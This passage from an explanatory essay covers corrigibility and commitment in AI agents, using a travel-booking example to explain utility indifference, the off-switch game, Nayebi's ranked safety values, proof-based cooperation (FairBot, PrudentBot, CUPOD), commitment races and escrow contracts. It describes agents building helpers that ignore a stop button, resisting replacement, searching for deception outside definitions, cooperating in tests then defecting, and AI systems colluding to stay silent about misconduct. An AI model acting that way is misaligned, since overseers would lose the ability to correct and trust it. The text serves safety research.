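Here f(a) is 70 − 5 = 65, so stopping is now worth 5 + 65 = 70, the same as planning. The correction depends only on the first action, so after a press the agent still does best by stopping safely. Soares and colleagues prove that it stops in this case, and that it won't accept any loss in U_N just to change the chance of a press.

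The flaw appears when the agent builds something. Suppose it writes a helper program to book flights, and making the helper obey the stop button lowers the normal score slightly, from 70 to 69.9. A helper that ignores the button would go on spending after a press, which U_S scores at −100. The agent compares them like this:

| Helper | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if someone presses | Correction | Total after a press |
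|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 69.9 | 5 | 64.9 | 69.9 |
| Ignores the button | 70 | −100 | 170 | 70 |

The correction compensates the agent for all the damage, so the agent prefers the helper that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the damage. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, lists as one of the method's goals that the AI should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself, but this formula doesn't achieve that.

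The formula also makes the agent act as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, which averages 5. If the agent arranges for the button to be pressed on tails, it counts only heads and values the arrangement at 10, although the chance of heads is still one half. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this. They expect the problem with helpers to be harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

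Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a safety layer whose key parts the agent has an incentive to protect. He proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break it.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Another approach is to leave the agent uncertain about what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses the off-switch game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In this model, such an agent has a reason to keep its off-switch because it can learn about what people want from their decisions to use it.

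For example, suppose the agent thinks a booking has a 60 percent chance of being worth 40 to the family and a 40 percent chance of being worth −50. Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4 on average. If the agent asks first and the family can tell good bookings from bad ones, they approve only the good ones, so asking is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. If they judge wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 24 − 44e, so the agent prefers to act without asking if e is above about 45 percent. It may also lose its reason to defer if it can get the same information from another source.

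Soares and colleagues object that uncertainty doesn't help if the mistake is in how the agent learns what people want. An agent designed to infer the family's wishes from hotel reviews could be very uncertain about those wishes and still resist when the family tried to replace its method.

### Nayebi's five ranked values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate values and ranks them:

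| Rank | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down |
| 2 | Access to the off-switch | Minus the change in the estimated chance that the switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in how well the agent expects a set of other goals to do |
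| 5 | The task | Usefulness, between −B and B |

The agent maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the weights α decrease down the list and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the size of the smallest impact that U₄ penalizes. If B is 1 and c is 0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions.

Suppose the agent is about to book a hotel without approval. Waiting for approval would raise its deference score from −1 to +1, which is worth 2 × 10 = 20. The agent would lose at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, or 19 in total, so waiting is always better. Nayebi uses similar comparisons for lying and for impact to prove that, in a single round, the agent's best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch working, tell the truth, have the least impact, and only then pursue the task.

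This doesn't guarantee a good result for people. In Nayebi's example, an overseer approves everything, so a fully corrigible agent carries out a harmful action. The trip agent would ask the family about every booking, and they would have to pay attention each time.

In practice, designers would have to train a model to estimate these scores, and the agent would plan imperfectly. For one round, Nayebi proves that

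probability of failure ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

where failure means acting without approval, lying, or having more impact than necessary. Each Δ is a safety margin, the least that the agent gains by avoiding one of these failures. With the weights above, the margins are 20 − 19 = 1 for acting without approval, 5 for lying and 0.5 for impact, so the first factor is 3.2. If both errors are 0.002, the probability of failure is at most 3.2 × 0.01 = 3.2 percent.

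The scoring error is the largest error in any possible situation. The paper's abstract mentions average squared error, but the theorems depend on the stricter measure. A trained model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in the few cases that an optimizer selects.

The theorem for several rounds is much more demanding, because an action that lowers the agent's score now might raise it later. Every margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible score in a round and γ is the weight the agent gives the next round relative to the present one. In the example, M is 29 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ must be below about 0.0085.

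Nayebi puts the highest workable γ at about 1/3 in the best case, but his conditions imply a lower limit. The margin for impact is less than α₄, while M is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. So γ must be below 1/9, and an agent that discounts the future so heavily could hardly plan ahead. He suggests capping the rewards when γ is larger, but this would tend to reduce the margins too.

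The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of rounds, because it multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. With γ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 168,000 after five rounds, so the guarantee is useful only if the errors are extremely small.

The theorem assumes that any helper the agent creates has the same five values. That assumption may fail if someone tampers with the agent. Nayebi uses the halting argument to prove that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever break the rules.

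Nayebi then considers a check that covers only a fixed number of steps. A verifier runs the agent many times in simulation, adds noise to the results to protect private data, and estimates how often the agent breaks the rules. This takes a reasonable amount of computing time. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of breaking the rules within those steps, but his test accepts any agent with an estimated rate below one quarter. An agent that breaks the rules in one run out of ten would usually pass, so the test can rule out frequent violations but cannot show that there are none.

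### Later work on shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) studies only part of corrigibility, leaving out honesty, the repair of safety measures and the behaviour of successors. It also drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. Nayebi's agent, by contrast, gets the lowest deference score for shutting itself down.

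Other researchers hope to produce these values through training. *The Veto Variable* discusses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable. This depends on whether the training carries over to unfamiliar situations. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) takes up AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's idea that machines should care for people as a mother cares for her child. It derives conditions under which a learned judgement about care survives further learning, but keeps the off-switch separate from what the machine learns to care about.

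### Why a strong optimizer ends up at the limit

Even an agent that keeps its constraint will often end up as close to the limit as it can get. Suppose an agent is planning a trip that may cost at most 2,000 euros, and enjoyment keeps rising with the amount spent. The best permitted trip then costs exactly 2,000 euros.

The same holds for many kinds of constraint. Let x be a permitted option that isn't at the limit, and y a forbidden option with a higher score. Suppose the agent can move gradually from x towards y, and the score f never falls below a straight line between the two:

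f(x + t(y − x)) ≥ (1 − t)f(x) + t f(y) > f(x), for t between 0 and 1

For a small enough t, the new option is still permitted and scores higher than x, so x wasn't the best permitted option. If the agent would prefer something beyond the limit, the best permitted option must be at the limit. Real options don't always vary smoothly, so the best permitted hotel may cost 1,700 euros. But an optimizer with more options will usually find one closer to the limit.

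Small errors in the specification therefore matter more. Suppose it leaves out a 60-euro tourist tax. If an agent picked trips with prices spread evenly between 1,000 and 2,000 euros, only the 6 percent that cost more than 1,940 would exceed the true limit. An optimizer that spends exactly 2,000 would exceed it every time.

The family could leave a margin by setting the limit at 1,940 euros, but the margin has to cover the largest error an optimizer could find. Nobody knows how to measure a margin for a rule such as "do not mislead the family", because a statement can mislead in many ways that the definition doesn't mention.

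Soares and colleagues object to penalties for deception because an agent that would still gain by deceiving people has a reason to search for ways to do it that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They consider this search dangerous even if the designers expect it to fail, and they argue against building "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". They would prefer an agent that never has an incentive to deceive.

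Their objection also applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to control hostile AI systems by making violations impossible. The objection is weaker against the spending limit than against specifications that capture only part of what people want.

Putting the constraint inside the agent's goals doesn't correct a faulty definition either. An agent that values "recorded spending is at most 2,000 euros" will preserve that condition, even though it omits the tax, and will still look for the best trip the condition permits. The agent has less reason to spend close to the limit if it gains nothing by doing so. If the family would enjoy a 1,700-euro trip as much as any more expensive one, they could give the agent a score that stops rising at 1,700 euros. A 60-euro tax would then leave them well within their budget.

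## Showing a proof to an independent agent

The hotel's pricing agent is outside the family's gate and has no goal tied to how much they spend, so a more generous budget rule doesn't affect it. Suppose the trip agent sends it the booking program and the proof that the program never commits more than 2,000 euros.

The pricing agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility, E[u | a]. Checking the proof can change its beliefs but not its utility function u. The proof can therefore change what the agent does only by changing which action has the highest expected utility.

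### Gaining from fewer options

In the 1950s Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear deterrence, described how a party to a conflict can gain by giving up some of its options. A *commitment* in this sense is a limit on one's own future actions that others can rely on. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack. If the enemy never learns that the bridge was burned, the general gains nothing.

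In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) recommends starting with very simple games, as Schelling did, when studying algorithms that reason about each other.

Suppose the rooms cost the hotel 1,200 euros to provide, and the pricing agent asks for 2,400 because it guesses that the family would pay that much. Once it has checked the proof, it can rule out a sale at that price. Unless another guest would pay more, it does best to ask for 2,000 and make 800 euros. The trip agent gets the lower price because it can't pay more than 2,000.

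The proof can also work against the family. If the pricing agent had guessed a limit of 1,700 euros, it learns from the proof that it can ask for 2,000. Even if that limit makes sense as a safeguard, the family would do better to prove a limit of 1,500 when bargaining.

### Seizing or trading

Suppose a strong optimizer can seize a resource from a weaker one. The resource is worth 10 to the stronger optimizer, which would lose 1 in seizing it. Trading for it would be worth 6 overall.

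The weaker party proves that it is peaceful, meaning that its program never harms anyone, whatever they do to it. Seizing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and trading is worth 6, so the stronger party seizes the resource. The proof may have made things worse. If the stronger party had expected, before the proof, an 80 percent chance of retaliation that would reduce its payoff by 5, seizing would have been worth 9 − 0.8 × 5 = 5, and it would have traded.

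Suppose the weaker party instead proves that its program will reduce the stronger party's payoff by 5 if the stronger party seizes, and will do nothing if it trades. Seizing is now worth 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, so trading is better. The proof has to cover both cases, because if the program made the same reduction after a trade, trading would be worth only 1 and the stronger party would seize.

Without the proof, the stronger party would find it hard to believe that the weaker party would respond. Suppose responding lowers the weaker party's payoff by 2 and doesn't bring the resource back. If the weaker party could decide after the seizure, it would have no reason to respond, and the stronger party could work this out in advance. A program with the response built in will carry it out anyway. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists binding conditional commitments of this kind, along with outside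 incentives that change the payoffs, as ways to get cooperation in a game played only once.

A proof that the program will attempt the response doesn't show that the attempt will succeed. If it succeeds with probability q, seizing is worth 9 − 5q on average, so trading, which is worth 6, is better only if q is above 0.6. This is the condition g < p × L from the first section, with g = 3, p = q and L = 5. A stronger optimizer that can block the response half the time gets an average of 6.5 by seizing, so the theorem no longer protects the weaker party.

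### Programs that read each other

The weaker party's program responds to what the other party does. A program can also respond to the other party's code. Game theorists study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. For example, the trip agent can send a deposit or keep the money, while the hotel's agent can hold a room or give it to someone else. Critch uses these payoffs, with the trip agent's first:

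| | Hotel cooperates | Hotel defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trip agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Trip agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players reason this way, they both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if they both cooperated.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's code before choosing. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

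One such program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 2 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. But the program is very fragile. Critch points out that it would defect against a copy of itself with one extra comment in the code.

A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what the opponent will do. If both programs do this in the obvious way, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

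### Cooperation from Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot never cooperates with a defector as long as its formal system is sound, because a sound system cannot prove the false statement that the defector cooperates.

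Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem. This is surprising because each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate, so both seem likely to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do in a version of this problem, and none of them got it right for a valid reason.

Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B mean "the second cooperates with the first". As before, □ means "T proves". T can prove each of these lines:

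1. □B → A, and □A → B. This follows from the code of the two programs.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements together gives a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

T therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so each finds the proof it was searching for. Löb's theorem, which kept the trip agent from trusting its successor's proofs, here lets two agents cooperate. The argument doesn't depend on the two programs having the same text, so they can be written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues note that the programs can also use different formal systems, under certain conditions.

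When FairBot meets DefectBot, a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation, so both defect and get 1 each. A player whose opponent submits FairBot gets 2 by also submitting FairBot, but at most 1 by submitting a program that defects against it. A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium.

A pair of DefectBots is also an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching programs while the other still defects. Exchanging proofs makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't force anyone to choose a program that cooperates.

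FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot needs a stronger system than T for the proof about DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof fails. If T is consistent, it cannot prove that a statement has no proof in T, because that would prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that T is consistent. It then cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but defects against CooperateBot.

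PrudentBot cooperates with programs that would punish defection but takes advantage of CooperateBot, which wouldn't. The stronger party in the seizure example treats its peaceful neighbour in much the same way. A proof that an AI system will always cooperate is therefore a poor defence against an optimizer like PrudentBot.

### Agents with limited computation

Barasz and colleagues worked mainly with agents that can search through proofs of any length. Critch showed that the result also holds for a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k characters.

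His version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose T proves, for every k:

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

If f grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k, T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) = k. The condition then describes how FairBot works, so the two copies cooperate when k is large enough. Critch extends this result to pairs of differently written programs, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Each program's limit on proof length must also grow with the length of its opponent's code.

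The limit on proof length can change what an agent does. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies CUPOD, which stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection". With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot and gets nothing, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

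Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other if the limit is large enough, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than FairBot. Each defects if it can prove that the other defects, so the same argument from Löb's theorem proves that both defect.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, showed that when FairBot meets CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, for one proof system and equal limits. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. In their proof system, the swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

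Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI agents. They also simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the kinds that earned more became more common. Every population ended up cooperating fully when the simulations assumed one answer to an open question about how long certain proofs are, and about 96 percent did under the opposite answer. Both results depend on which programs were in the population and on each program reading the others exactly.

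These proof searches are finite, but nobody runs them because trying every possible text would take far too long. Duclaux and colleagues instead establish each outcome by proving what the programs would do. More practical designs give up some certainty. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a language model reads the opponent's code and infers what it means, without a formal proof. The model could misinterpret the code, or a capable opponent could write code that misleads it.

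### Code that nobody can check

In all these games, each program receives its opponent's real code. But the trip agent could show the hotel one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this possibility can remove all the benefits of exchanging code.

Suppose each player can replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like. The opponent responds only to what it sees, so the replacement doesn't change its response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player then always gains by switching to a lookalike that defects. The only equilibrium outcomes left are those of the original game, so both players defect.

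Testing an agent doesn't solve this problem if the agent can tell a test from an actual deal, because it could cooperate in the test and defect afterwards. Partial information can still help. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs generally cooperated more when they knew more about each other, with some exceptions when they knew very little. Duclaux and colleagues also see a danger in this, because cooperation between AI systems can mean collusion. Some safety methods rely on one AI system reporting another's misconduct, and two systems that can read each other's code might agree to stay silent.

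Proving anything useful about a powerful AI system may be impossible even with its real code, because the system is likely to contain a very large neural network. The trip agent can't use FairBot against a pricing agent it can't analyse. The conditional response in the seizure example avoids this difficulty because it depends on what the stronger party does, so only the weaker party's program has to be simple enough for a proof.

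The proof can deter the stronger party only if that party takes it into account. A proved response doesn't deter a program that seizes resources without considering the consequences. The weaker party then loses the resource, and loses a further 2 by carrying out the response. The program's designers might have chosen differently if they had known about the response, but once the program is running, only someone who can change it can act on the proof.

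### Who commits first

An optimizer that understands commitments can make one of its own. Suppose that, in the seizure example, trading gives the weaker party 4 and losing the resource leaves it with nothing. The result depends on who commits first:

| Commitments | Stronger party | Weaker party |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| The weaker party first proves that it will respond to a seizure | 6 | 4 |
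| The stronger party first proves that it will seize in any case | 9 | 0 |
| Both commit before seeing the other's proof | 4 | −2 |

If the stronger party commits first, the weaker party gives in, because it would lose 2 more by committing to respond. Each party therefore wants to commit first. If both hurry, they may end up with the outcome in the last row, which is worse for both than trading. The same can happen with the rooms. If the hotel proves that it will never accept less than 2,100 euros and the trip agent proves that it will never pay more than 2,000, there is no sale, even though the rooms cost the hotel only 1,200.

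Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, discusses this danger for "consequentialists", by which he means agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether another party created its present options by acting maliciously. It gives in to a threat whenever it expects resisting to turn out worse, which rewards whoever made the threat first. An agent could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, but that is also a commitment, and it may come too late or clash with someone else's.

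One suggested remedy is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. The hotel and the trip agent would then see that 2,100 and 2,000 are incompatible, and either could withdraw. But the parties would have to agree on the delay beforehand, and they might start a new race over who has to withdraw.

It is unclear whether a superintelligent system would find a better answer. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that such a system could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other party. In April 2025 the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might keep a small clash between commitments from escalating into disaster.

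A proof can make an extortionist's threat as credible as a victim's promise to respond. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that reliable commitments can support threats and harmful coordination, and suggest that some contracts might need extra approval before an Airlock enforces them.

### A host that both sides can check

Remote attestation lets an agent check which program is running on someone else's computer. A chip in that computer computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key stored in the chip. The agent checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. If the fingerprints match, a proof about the published code also applies to the running program, provided that the chip works as claimed and nobody has stolen its key.

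Attestation applies only to the machine that was checked. The hotel could confirm that the trip agent's booking program has a limit of 2,000 euros, but the family might have a second agent with another credit card. The pricing agent would then be wrong to assume the family can't pay more.

Ciliberto and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by having both parties use a host they can check. In their full travel contract, the family hire a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. Before they sign, both parties use remote attestation to confirm which version of the Airlock is running. Anyone can operate the host, because the parties check the software instead of relying on the operator's word.

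The agency's fee is 300 euros, separate from the 2,000-euro travel budget. Suppose the work costs the agency 200 euros and is worth 500 to the family. The agency could keep the money and do nothing if the family paid first, and the family could refuse to pay if the agency worked first. Each side might therefore turn down a deal that would benefit both.

The contract solves this with an *escrow*, which is money that the Airlock holds until the work is done. The agency's agent can claim the 300 euros through a tool called "settle", and Goal(s) means that state s has confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. The tool's model allows no states at all unless Goal holds. Since the agent must prove that the model allows at least one state, it can't make the call without proving the goal. If the settlement procedure has already been proved safe, and no control steps come between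 the view and the call, the obligation reduces to

∀s: if View(s) = v and C(s), then Goal(s).

If the agent claims the money while the visa is pending, this statement is false and the Airlock rejects the call. Once the visa is granted and the rooms are confirmed, the agent can prove the statement. The Airlock then releases the money without asking the family, so they can't withhold payment for finished work. If the visa office refuses, or 30 days pass first, the Airlock refunds the family.

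The escrow removes the risk that the other party will cheat, but the agency may still do all the work and then have the visa refused. If the chance of refusal is r, the agency's expected profit is 300 × (1 − r) − 200 euros, which is positive only if r is below one third.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that a contract of this type can end in at most one of three ways: it never starts, it pays out from a state in which the goal holds, or it terminates as agreed. The contract works as a conditional commitment by both sides, much like those in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but neither party has to prove anything about the other's program. Both parties only need to trust the Airlock and the models of its tools.

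The agency's agent starts as an independent optimizer with its own interests. Once it runs inside the Airlock, it acts through a gate and stays within the budget because it has no way to exceed it.

The agency still needs an incentive to sign. It accepts the gate because it expects the fee to be worth more than the work. The stronger party in the seizure example would not accept a similar contract worth 6 while it could get 9 by seizing the resource. Something outside the contract would first have to make seizing less attractive.
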